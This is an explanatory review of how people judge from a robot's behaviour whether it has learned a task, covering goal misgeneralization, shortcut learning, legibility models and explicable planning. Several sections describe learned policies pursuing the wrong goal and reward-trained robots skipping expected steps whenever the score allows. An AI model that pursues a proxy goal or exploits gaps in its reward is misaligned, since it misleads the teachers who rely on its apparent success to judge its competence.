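# Can people tell from a robot's behaviour whether it has understood a task?

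## What a teacher sees and what a teacher needs to know

Some robots learn new tasks from people after leaving the factory. A person shows the robot what to do, scores its attempts or steps in when an attempt goes wrong, and the robot's software adjusts how it acts. Names for the field include human-robot teaching and, when the lesson is a live exchange, interactive task learning. The teacher is the person who shows, rewards, corrects or approves the behaviour while the robot learns. An observer is anyone who judges the robot from its visible behaviour, whether or not they can intervene. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, note that teachers generally cannot see the robot's internal state, so they have to infer from its behaviour whether it has learned anything. Scheutz, in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive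 Task Learning*, asks how an instructor can determine that a machine has fully acquired a task, and whether a demonstration by the machine would be enough.

Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to put the red cup on a tray. The cup stands in a row with other cups, and in every lesson it happens to be the leftmost one. The teacher has not noticed this. After the lessons, the robot picks up the red cup on its own and sets it on the tray.

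The teacher has now seen one correct performance. The rules "take the red cup" and "take the leftmost cup" would both have produced exactly the same movements. Nothing in the lessons or the performance gives the teacher reason to favour one rule over the other.

### Result, goal and generalisation

The result is whether the red cup ended up on the tray this time, which anyone in the room can see. The goal is whether the robot is trying to move red cups or left-hand cups, and a teacher can't tell which by watching the same arrangement, however many times. Generalisation is whether the robot will still succeed when the scene changes, such as when the cups are in a different order, the table is different or the light is worse.

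Having the right goal is different from generalising well. A robot with the leftmost rule could succeed for months in a kitchen where somebody always puts the red cup on the left, and a robot that is after the right object can still miss it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a small system's success rate fell by 21.3 percentage points, to 67.3%, when the layout of objects changed. It attributes the drop to the movement module's limited ability to adapt to unfamiliar placements, which is closer to clumsiness than to a wrong goal.

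For a teacher's purposes, a robot has understood a task when it has learned a policy that leads it to pursue the intended goal across the situations the teacher cares about, not only those already seen. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. A good result on one attempt is evidence of understanding, though sometimes weak evidence, and is not part of the definition.

The definition is behavioural and borrows from *Goal Misgeneralization*. In that paper, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the task well there without further tuning. They don't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it, and they note that several goals may fit the same behaviour. The definition therefore leaves open whether a robot has concepts of "red" or "cup" as people do.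 It is also relative to the teacher, since someone whose kitchen never changes can ask less of the robot than someone who lends it to the neighbours.

Cases like the leftmost cup are easy to produce. They are usually called *goal misgeneralization*, which means that a learner keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard example, a video-game agent that learned to run through levels and collect a coin. When experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which cheese always lay in the upper right corner of a maze during training. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent still navigated competently to that corner.

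A failure similar to the red cup example has since been found in physical robots. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and put out arm movements. They changed only the instruction, asking for a different object that the arm could see and reach. In six real scenes, the two models tested picked up the usual object in 74.2% and 90.8% of trials, and the requested one in 5.8% and 3.3%. Yet in the simulated version of the test, all four models succeeded at least 98% of the time with the usual instruction, so a teacher who only ever asked for the usual object would have seen almost no failures.

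Jiang and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that a simple statistical readout could recover which object the new instruction named. The networks contained this information, but it did not steer the arm. Under the behavioural definition, this robot has not understood the task, regardless of what its network contains.

Some experiments clearly separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world, with an expert partner to follow. When they turned its view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent pursued the wrong goal, skilfully following the partner around every obstacle and collecting repeated penalties. But according to *A Review of the Evidence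 for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the two failures are often hard to tell apart because, in real-world settings, a wrong goal may itself show up as incompetence.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) modified LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks on which leading policies score above 90%, by moving objects, changing instructions and so on. With objects in new positions, most scores fell to around zero, although one policy scored 38% on one group of tasks. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed on air. An observer could say that the robot wants the wrong thing (that spot on the table) or that it cannot see. Either description leads to the same decision about whether to leave it alone in the kitchen.

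### How robots learn from people

The simplest way to teach a robot is learning from demonstration. The teacher performs the task, often by moving the robot's arm by hand or by remote control, while the robot records its camera and joint readings at each moment and what the arm did next. Training then adjusts the policy until its output in each recorded situation is close to the teacher's action. Engineers write the policy as π(a | o), the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. In the older, offline form, all the demonstrations are collected before learning begins. Small errors then compound, as Dallas and colleagues describe, because the arm drifts slightly and reaches situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it has no example to follow.

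Learning from reward needs no demonstration. The teacher, or an automatic rule, scores what the robot does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes how Bradley Knox and colleagues taught a robot named Nexi to navigate around people. The only training signal came from presses of two buttons, one for positive reward and one for negative.

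With corrections, the robot acts and the teacher steps in when something goes wrong, often by taking over the arm. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined all three methods in one system that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. They count every corrective movement as a good action, which they say is reasonable if human experts always correct well. They also say that corrections are not enough on their own, because stepping in disrupts the task, even expert operators vary in quality, and interventions fix large mistakes but do little for subtle matters such as overall speed.

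None of the three methods solves the red-cup problem. The demonstrations fit both rules, and so do the rewards, since the teacher is right to press the positive button every time. Corrections help least, because a robot following the leftmost rule makes no visible mistakes in the lessons, so the teacher never has a reason to step in.

Changing the lessons does help. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, taught a real robot arm one task filmed from one camera position and a second task filmed from another. When asked for the second task under the first camera, the arm did the first. They call this shortcut learning, where the shortcut is a misleading cue, not a skipped step. It can arise whenever a relevant feature (which object) and an irrelevant one (which camera) vary together in the lessons. For two batches of lessons that share no features,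 they measure the link between the relevant and irrelevant features by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The value is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety of both features within the batches. With no variety, C is 0, the value is 1, and the learner can use either feature equally well.

Xing and colleagues raised success on the unfamiliar pairings from 0.2 to 0.75 simply by adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. But adding variety doesn't always help. In a simulated test, they increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own positions, and success on new pairings fell to zero. A teacher who slides the whole row of cups around the table but keeps the red cup leftmost adds the same unhelpful kind of variety.

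In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) took the remedy further. They rearranged LIBERO's demonstrations by computer so that almost no object stayed in its original place, and gave the policy an explicit list of objects and positions. On the test that swaps objects around, their policy succeeded in 94% of attempts in one group of tasks and in just over half in two others, where no earlier policy they compared had passed 20%. When they shuffled the listed positions but left the camera images correct, success in the first group fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was using the positions it was given. These are a small company's own results, from one training run in simulation. Still, they are good evidence that the failures above came largely from the demonstrations and are not a fixed property of robots that learn.

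### Why a robot does things nobody showed it

Teachers tend to expect a learner to do the task their way. Whether a robot does so depends on how its training scores its behaviour. A robot trained only to imitate is penalised for departing from the demonstrated actions, so it behaves like its teacher in familiar scenes. According to Amin and colleagues, such a robot can at best perform as well as the demonstrations. A robot trained only to maximise reward or minimise a cost function isn't penalised for doing the task differently from its teacher.

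The reward in their own system depends only on how long an attempt takes and whether it succeeds. Each time step subtracts one point until the attempt ends, and failure subtracts a large penalty. A successful attempt of 300 steps therefore scores −300 and one of 200 steps scores −200. The score does not depend on whether the robot resembles a person, what order it does the steps in or how easy it is to follow. If skipping a movement saves fifty steps and the attempt still counts as a success, training favours skipping it. In practice the method keeps the policy fairly close to the behaviour already collected, including human demonstrations, so the policy departs from that behaviour gradually. The behaviour does still change, and on the hardest tasks the number of successful completions per hour more than doubled.

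What the robot learns then depends on what counts as success. In one test, Amin and colleagues accepted a folded T-shirt only if the collar faced up, because they wanted to see whether training could remove a habit of folding it face down. A rater who ignored collars would have rewarded both folds. The learner can do anything the score leaves out in whatever way saves time.

### Three things that make the steps hard to follow

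A shortcut is a way of completing a task, or seeming to, that skips steps the teacher expected. Suppose a teacher rinses each plate before putting it in the dishwasher, but the robot loads the plates unrinsed. The dishwasher may clean them anyway, in which case rinsing wasted water, or it may leave food on them. The teacher sees the same omission in both cases and has to decide whether rinsing was part of the task or only a habit.

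Parallel actions are steps carried out at the same time by one robot with several limbs or by several robots. A two-armed robot making breakfast can butter toast with one hand and pour coffee with the other. Someone checking the toast may not see whether the cup was under the spout.

A robot's behaviour is harder to follow when the robot moves quickly. A person demonstrating how to sort cutlery into a drawer places perhaps one fork every two seconds. A faster-than-demonstration policy, which works more quickly than the people who demonstrated the task, might place several pieces a second. A watcher can still inspect the full drawer afterwards, but can no longer tell whether the robot looked at each piece or simply relied on the order in which they lay.

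Scheutz combined all three in a thought experiment. A robot is told to assemble a chest of drawers from the manual. It finds shortcuts and other ways of gripping the parts, uses several grippers at once, perhaps joins some pieces differently to make the chest more stable, and works faster than any human could. Halfway through, the person watching can no longer make sense of its steps and can tell only that it has stopped following the manual. Scheutz asked whether people could still judge that the system had understood the task, but he offered no data.

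### What different kinds of evidence can show

A direct test would need one robot that has learned "red" and another that has learned "leftmost". Participants would watch one of them and predict which cup it will take after someone swaps the cups, and the experimenter would compare their predictions with what the robot does. The test needs both robots because if every robot in a study has learned its task, a participant who always answers "yes, it understood" gets a perfect score without judging anything.

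Few studies look like that, and much of the research measures related properties instead. Formal models calculate what an observer should infer from a motion or a plan, given assumptions about what that observer expects. Some model legibility, which is how quickly and confidently someone who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion so far. Others model predictability, which is how well a motion matches what someone who knows the goal expects, or explicability, which is how close a whole plan comes to one the observer would have expected. These properties matter for working alongside a robot. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) observes that an assistive arm can do its job correctly and still not reveal whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. But a legible motion may not show which rule the robot is following.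 An arm that heads straight for the red cup from the start is perfectly legible, yet it would have taken the same path under the leftmost rule.

Case reports, such as the one about the robot that grasped air, show that a failure or a strange success can happen. They seldom record how often it happens or whether an ordinary observer would have noticed. Observation studies are more helpful because they record how people interpret a learning robot's behaviour. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. People suggested feedback, corrective advice and demonstrations, which addressed how the robot moved, what it achieved or what it knew about the room. These answers are good evidence of what teachers care about, but they don't show whether people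 were right about what the robots had learned. There is reason to doubt that they were, because in some of the 20 studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, people mistook scripted gaze and movement for learning when nothing in the robot was changing.

In experiments on speed, parallel actions and trust, researchers often ask participants how comfortable they felt, how much they liked the robot or how far they would rely on it. These ratings are relevant to task understanding only if the researchers also know where the robot succeeds and where it fails. They can then check whether trust is calibrated, meaning high where the robot succeeds and low where it fails. Studies of correction have the advantage that people must act on their judgement, so an experimenter can count the errors they fail to correct. In other studies, researchers change the evidence itself by choosing what the teacher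 sees. For example, somebody swaps the cups before asking whether the robot has understood.

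## How motion reveals a goal: the model and its tests

People who watch an arm reach across a table can often tell what it is reaching for before it gets there. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) built a mathematical model of this inference, and a large body of later work on readable robot motion builds on it. They borrowed from psychology the principle that people expect anyone with a goal to pursue it efficiently. A hand that moves toward a cup and away from a plate is probably reaching for the cup, because that would be an inefficient way to get to the plate.

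Observers can use the same expectation to make inferences in two directions. Legibility depends on inferring an unknown goal from the motion, and predictability on inferring the motion from a known goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the two properties to handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the page. In a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what a friend would expect to find there.

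### The observer's calculation

In the model, the observer has a list of possible goals and a cost function, C, that measures how inefficient a path is, which can simply be the path's length. The observer expects efficient paths but doesn't rule out inefficient ones. A path's probability falls exponentially as C grows, in proportion to exp(−C).

Suppose the arm started at S and has now reached Q. For each goal G on the list, the observer considers all the routes from S to G, gives the efficient ones more weight, and works out what share of the weight belongs to routes that begin with the path so far. Adding up every possible route is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest route stand in for the whole sum. Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

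P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is the probability the observer gave the goal before the arm moved. C(path so far) is the cost of the path so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of finishing the trip from Q, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip from the start. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The fraction compares reaching G by way of the observed path with going straight there, so a smaller detour makes the goal more probable.

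The legibility score averages this probability over the whole motion:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the robot's actual goal, both integrals run from the start to the finishing time T, and f(t) is a weight that is larger at the beginning, such as T − t. A robot scores well if observers give the right goal a high probability early on. The maximum score is 1, reached only if the observer is certain of the right goal from the first instant. The predictability score is exp(−C) for the completed path, so the most predictable path is the one with the lowest C.

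### Two cups and a bend in the path

In this example, the robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the right-hand of two cups, which are at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). The cost is twice the path length, and the observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely to be the goal. The cups are equally far from the start, so V_G(S) is the same for both and cancels. The cost of the path so far also cancels, so only the remaining distances to the cups matter.

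Halfway along the straight line, the hand is at (0.5, 2). From there the right cup is 2.06 units away and the left cup 2.5. The difference is 0.44, which the cost function doubles to 0.88, and exp(0.88) is about 2.4. The odds are therefore 2.4 to 1 in favour of the right cup, a probability of about 71%.

If the hand instead swings out to (1, 2) and then goes straight up, the right cup is 2 units away at the bend and the left cup 2.83, so the odds rise to 5.2 to 1 and the probability to about 84%. The bent path is 4.24 units long, about 3% longer than the straight path's 4.12. It already helps a quarter of the way along, where the observer gives the right cup a probability of 64%, compared with 58% on the straight path. If the hand moves at a steady speed and the weight is T − t, the legibility score is 0.64 for the straight path and 0.69 for the bent one.

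The bent path is less predictable. Because it is less efficient, it is only about 80% as probable as the straight path to an observer who knows that the robot wants the right cup. Neither path is better on both properties because the start of a direct reach to the right is also a fairly good start for a reach to the left. The robot loses a little efficiency by swinging out, but this makes its path a bad way of reaching the left cup.

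How much they differ depends on the scene. The closer together the cups are, the more the hand has to exaggerate its motion. In a row of three cups, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations with an obstacle, the optimised path passed closer to it than an observer would expect, because this made the goal clearer.

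### Tests with people watching videos

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people see this difference. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching toward one of two objects that stood close together. They cropped out the human's head so that viewers could not infer the goal from the eyes. Each made one reach that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility. The researchers slowed the videos so that timing, which can also carry information, would not affect the results.

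Some participants first drew the path they expected, then watched both videos and rated how well each matched their drawing on a scale from 1 to 7. The more predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average. Others saw a single video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. Guesses averaged 6.75 points for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones. Random guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5.

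Both results went the way the model predicted, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure. For HERB, the predictability result failed, as participants found the supposedly legible path at least as expected as the direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come round the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. A third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The formula needs a cost function, and these people didn't share one, because what an observer considers efficient depends on what they believe the robot's body can do.

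The two-cup example shows a further difficulty. If the hand swings out to (10, 2) on its way to the right cup, its path is nearly five times as long as it needs to be. At that point, the model's observer is 98% sure that the robot is reaching for the right cup, but a person would more likely conclude that it had broken down. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) addresses this by making the path as legible as possible while keeping its cost below a ceiling β, a limit the paper calls a trust region.

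To find out where the ceiling should be, the researchers made seven paths for the simulated dot, from the fully direct one up to β = 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Each person saw only one path, so the test did not measure whether people get used to odd motion. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall after that, but it did not fall significantly. At the highest setting, though, most people either answered almost at once or waited until the end, which suggested the middle of the path was confusing them.

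The researchers showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal, rate their confidence and rate how strongly they believed that the robot was heading for neither object. Confidence was higher at 40 than at either extreme. At 320, people were significantly more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object, a possibility that the model's list of goals did not include. The trust region keeps robots away from motions that the model handles badly, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it doesn't fix the model.

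### When the observer is in the way

People watching a video of a robot have nothing to do but guess its goal. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) instead had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor, placing stickers on easels as if inspecting a factory. They met a wheeled robot head-on each time. The corridor, built from room dividers in a laboratory, was 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long.

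The robot ran five control programs in turn. One made its destination legible, with the two ends of the corridor as the possible goals. Three others made it clear on which side the robot would pass. One of these kept to a randomly assigned side, and the other two adapted to how the person was walking. The fifth program was not designed to signal anything.

Making the destination legible was no better than not signalling. The efficient path to one end of a corridor is a very inefficient way to reach the other, so the straight path is already both the most predictable and the most legible, and there is nothing to exaggerate. A pedestrian also needs to know whether to step left or right, not which end the robot is going to. Goyal and colleagues measured how long before the closest point of each encounter the robot and pedestrian were on course to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres.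 This was between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds with the three passing-side programs, 0.28 seconds with no signalling, and 0.08 seconds with the legible destination. Participants also rated the two adaptive programs as the most competent.

The result is a good reason to choose the list of goals carefully, but it is weaker evidence that people understood the robot better. The researchers chose the timing measure after the experiment, and a robot that moves aside early will improve it even if the person has understood nothing. The passing-side programs did at least twice as much of the avoiding as the destination program. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers didn't differ significantly between any of the programs.

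They also looked at distraction. Dividing the cost by a number λ makes the observer less sensitive to inefficiency, so a large λ can represent someone who isn't paying much attention. The two-cup example set the cost at twice the path length, which is the same as dividing the length by a λ of 0.5. With a λ of 1, the probability halfway along the straight path drops from 71% to 61%, and the probability at the bend drops from 84% to 70%. As λ grows, both approach 50%, where the observer learns nothing about the goal from the motion.

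A second group of 45 people walked the same corridor while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The researchers compared only the two adaptive programs and the one without signals. The ratings no longer differed clearly between the programs, but encounters still resolved earlier with the adaptive ones, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds against 0.81, and people walked more smoothly beside one of them than beside the robot that didn't signal. Despite the paper's title, the formal comparison between distracted and undistracted walkers found no evidence that distraction changed any program's advantage, so the missing differences in the ratings are at most a hint that it did. The walkers' behaviour gives some reason to think people can adjust to a robot's motion without giving it much thought.

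### Motion compared with words and lights

A robot can also announce what it is about to do. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on one robot, the four-legged Spot. Each of the 210 participants watched ten short videos and picked Spot's next action from six options. The videos showed Spot meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, turning, passing someone or setting off.

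| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or bowing | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text on the robot | about 88% |

Without a signal, people's predictions were about as accurate as random guesses. Body movement roughly tripled their accuracy but lowered people's average confidence from 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between signals. Adding a second signal that agreed with speech, text or lights didn't make predictions more accurate.

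The comparison was somewhat unfair to motion. Cohen and colleagues designed the postures by hand and did not optimise them for legibility, whereas the text more or less stated the answer ("TURNING LEFT"). They also warn that online videos may overstate how well explicit signals work, since real streets are noisy and people don't always have a clear view of the robot.

A sign is useful to a teacher only if it depends on whatever determines the robot's next action. For example, a display based on the networks inside Jiang and colleagues' robot arms could have shown the requested object while the arm reached for the usual one.

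### Learning what observers expect

The interviews with five people about HERB exposed the model's main weakness, which is that someone has to specify the observer's cost function. Researchers usually assume that the observer and the robot share the same one, an assumption Pagliarani and colleagues call convenient but restrictive. An observer does not have to reproduce the robot's calculations. Pagliarani and colleagues propose asking people to demonstrate or approve motions for a known goal, then fitting a probability distribution to the results. Records of when people intervene could then refine the distribution, with uninterrupted motions counted as closer to what people expect. This would measure predictability without anyone having to guess the cost function.

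Other researchers have tried to learn the observer's side of legibility from data. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, trained a neural network to score how strongly each point on an arm's path suggests a given goal. The system adds up the scores along the path for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities, so it can handle new arrangements and different numbers of objects. In principle the training data could come from people, since the share of viewers who guess each goal is the kind of probability the network has to predict.

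Wallkötter and colleagues trained the network on simulated paths that four existing hand-made models had scored. It matched those models about 90% of the time, including in new scenes. This shows that one network can imitate several theories of how an observer interprets motion, but it doesn't show whether any of them describes people well. To reach 80% accuracy, the network needed about 10,000 examples, which the researchers say is too many for people to label by hand.

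Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, made legibility adjustable. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an output. Here, one diffusion model generates a path according to a setting that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (most predictable) to 1 (most legible), and a second turns the path into arm movements. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the paths became steadily clearer as the researchers raised the setting, and at the top setting the arm always reached its target. The researchers scored clarity with a formula, and no human participants have judged the motions yet.

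Even so, Shi and colleagues can make a reach clearer or more obscure without changing its goal. This matters to teachers because how readable a robot's motion is can depend on how its engineers chose to present it, regardless of how well the robot learned the task.

### A destination is less than a task

The model depends on a list of possible goals that the observer already has. In nearly all of the reaching studies, these goals are places or objects, such as the left cup and the right cup. A teacher is usually unsure about something else. In the earlier example, where the red cup was always leftmost, the teacher can see which cup the robot is going for, but not which of the two rules it is following.

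Suppose the teacher puts both rules on the list as separate goals. Since they lead to the same cup, the cheapest way to finish the trip is the same under either rule, wherever the hand happens to be. The two exponential terms in the formula are then identical, and dividing one probability by the other leaves:

P(red | path) / P(leftmost | path) = P(red) / P(leftmost)

The hand's path, whether straight, curved or roundabout, should not change the teacher's beliefs about the two rules at all, so legible motion cannot help here. It may give a teacher more time to stop an arm that is heading for the wrong cup, but in this case the arm is heading for the right one.

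The formula becomes useful again if somebody rearranges the cups. With the red cup on the right and a blue one on the left, the two rules lead to different cups, and even a straight reach begins to make one rule more likely than the other before the hand is halfway. The new arrangement resolves the uncertainty, but a teacher who has never thought of the leftmost rule has no particular reason to try it.

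The list can also lack the robot's real goal. When Zhou and colleagues took away the salad dressing, their simulated arm reached for the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. A list of the objects on the table would not have included that spot, so the formula would have divided all the probability among the remaining objects. The people who came to believe in "neither" reasoned better than the model in this respect. One could add "none of these" to the list, but the formula would then need an estimate of the path a robot with no listed goal is likely to take.

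The model also assumes that the robot is competent. It treats every departure from the direct path as evidence about the goal, so it cannot represent an arm that is reaching for the left cup but moves badly. If poor calibration carried such an arm through the point (0.5, 2), the observer in the worked example would be 71% sure that it was reaching for the right cup. Robots often move badly while they are still learning, which is when their teachers most need to know what they are trying to do.

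## Unexpected plans: measuring distance from what people expect

Clearing a table takes dozens of reaches. Someone watching a robot do it may recognise the goal of every reach and still wonder why it carried the glasses out one at a time. That is a question about the robot's plan, the sequence of actions that takes it from the starting situation to the goal.

For a single reach, researchers can assume that people expect the robot's arm to move in a roughly straight line. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) points out that whole tasks have no comparable default. People's expectations depend on what they think the robot can do and how much effort they think each step takes.

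### Two models of the same robot

A planning robot works from a model of its task. The model lists the facts that can be true or false (such as "the cup is on the table"), the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. It also specifies what must be true before each action, what the action changes and its cost. The robot's software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at a low total cost.

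A person watching a robot also has a model of it, usually a vaguer one than the robot's own. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) treat the person's model as a second planning model of what the person believes the robot can do, knows and wants. It can differ from the robot's own model in any part, including the goal. It may also depend on things that have little to do with the task, such as the robot's appearance. According to *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the more human-like a household robot looked, the more often people expected explanations that mentioned mental capacities.

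*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot waiter that cannot pass between two tables. The customers don't know this, so they expect it to take the short route and are surprised when it goes the long way round. The long route is the best one according to the robot's model of the task, but the short route is best according to the customers' model.

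Explicability measures how far apart the two plans are. If π is the robot's plan, and D is some measure of the distance between two plans, then in its simplest form the score is:

E(π) = −min D(π, π′)

Here π′ ranges over the plans the person expects, which Sreedharan and colleagues usually take to be the optimal ones in the person's model. The minimum means the robot's plan is compared with the nearest of these, so the robot isn't penalised for choosing one of several equally sensible orders. A plan that exactly matches an expected one gets the highest possible score, 0.

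A robot can use this score in planning by searching for the plan with the lowest sum of cost and distance. It can't always adopt the person's favourite plan, because that plan may have a very high cost or, as with the gap between the tables, be impossible.

### Three ways to measure distance

Kulkarni and colleagues took three distance measures from earlier research on planning. All of them run from 0 to 1. The action distance compares which actions appear in the two plans and ignores their order. If A and A′ are the two sets of actions:

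action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both sets) / (number of actions in either set)

The causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links instead of actions. A causal link joins two successive actions when the first makes something true that the second needs. For example, picking up a cup makes it possible to put the cup down somewhere else.

The state-sequence distance compares the situations the plans pass through, step by step. Each situation is a set of facts, and the difference d between two situations is again 1 minus the share of facts they have in common. If the longer plan has n steps and the shorter one n′:

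state-sequence distance = (1/n) × [d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ′ + (n − n′)]

The last term adds the maximum difference of 1 for every step of the longer plan that has no counterpart in the shorter one.

### A cup and a plate

Suppose a robot has to move a cup and a plate from the left end of a table to the right end. The person expects four steps: pick up the cup, put it down on the right, pick up the plate, put it down on the right. Moving the plate first would be equally acceptable to them. To keep the calculations short, this example describes a situation only by where the cup and the plate are.

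| What the robot does | Goal met? | Action distance | Causal-link distance | State-sequence distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the plate first, then the cup | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the same four steps with two arms at once | Yes | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Pushes both across on a tray | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves the cup, then stops with the plate in its hand | No | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With two arms, the robot performs exactly the expected actions, so the action distance is 0. One of the three expected causal links disappears, because the robot no longer has to put the cup down to free a hand for the plate. The situations differ more. After the first step, the person expects the robot to be holding the cup and the plate to still be on the left, but the robot is holding both. The two situations share one fact out of three, so they differ by 2/3. After the second step, the cup is where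 the person expects it, but the plate has arrived early, which adds another 2/3. The expected plan has two more steps with no counterpart in the robot's plan, and these add 2. The total is 3.33, which divided by 4 gives 0.83.

If the cup and plate are on a tray, the robot can push the tray across in a single action. The person expected none of this, so all three distances are 1, even though the cup and plate end up exactly where they should. The state-sequence distance doesn't reflect the correct outcome because it compares the robot's first situation with the expected first situation and never compares the final ones.

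The robot in the last row has failed, yet its plan is closer to what the person expected than the tray plan or the two-armed plan. The sum of the three distances, which Kulkarni and colleagues use to find the nearest expected plan, is 0.83 for the failed plan, 1.17 for the two-armed plan and 3 for the tray plan. Formally, the comparison isn't fair, because explicability is meant only for plans that reach the goal. That restriction makes sense when the robot's model of the task is correct, but a teacher whose robot is still learning can't assume that it is.

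### How well the distances match people's judgements

People don't calculate these distances, so Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether the distances could predict human ratings. They generated 40 plans for a simulated self-driving car that had to change lanes, pass a parked emergency vehicle or cross a junction. Twenty licensed drivers, who knew the car's starting point and goal, each watched about eight plans and marked every action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable.

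One plan moved the car into the next lane before switching on the indicator. It contains the same actions as the normal manoeuvre, so its action distance is 0. A useful prediction therefore also has to account for the order of the actions.

The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the person's model from the majority answers. The drivers split almost evenly on two questions, including whether the car should signal when it starts to drift from the centre of its lane. The researchers reasonably left both out of the model, but they therefore had no single set of expectations on those points from which to measure distance.

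The researchers then fitted several statistical methods that predict the score from the three distances. The best, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees and accounted for about 90% of the variation in the drivers' scores. Ridge regression, which adds up the distances with fixed weights, accounted for only 54%, so people's sense of what is odd is apparently not a simple sum. Random forests can fit their training data very closely, so testing on new problems gives better evidence. The researchers used the fitted score to plan for 13 new driving problems, and ten people rated the results. They scored the explicable plan higher than the most efficient plan on all 13 problems, including seven where the explicable plan was less efficient.

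A second study used a Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot that delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The researchers had only 40 rated examples to learn from, and an expert wrote the person's model. The fit was weaker, at 75%. Nine people then rated plans for eight new problems and again preferred the explicable ones. Whenever the delivery included a drink, the explicable plan was less efficient, because the robot made separate trips for the cup and the device.

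This is good evidence that distance from an expected plan measures something people notice. It can't show whether people use surprise to detect misunderstanding. The researchers' planner had generated every plan to reach the goal, so a low rating meant that a successful robot had done something odd.

### Conforming or explaining

A robot with an unexpected plan has two main options. It can switch to a less efficient plan that is closer to what the person expects, or it can keep its own plan and explain it, so that the person's model changes and the plan stops looking odd. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) treats an explanation as a list of corrections to the person's model. The explanation is complete if, once the person accepts the corrections, no other plan looks better than the robot's. The shortest complete explanation leaves out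 every difference between the person's model and the robot's that doesn't matter to the plan.

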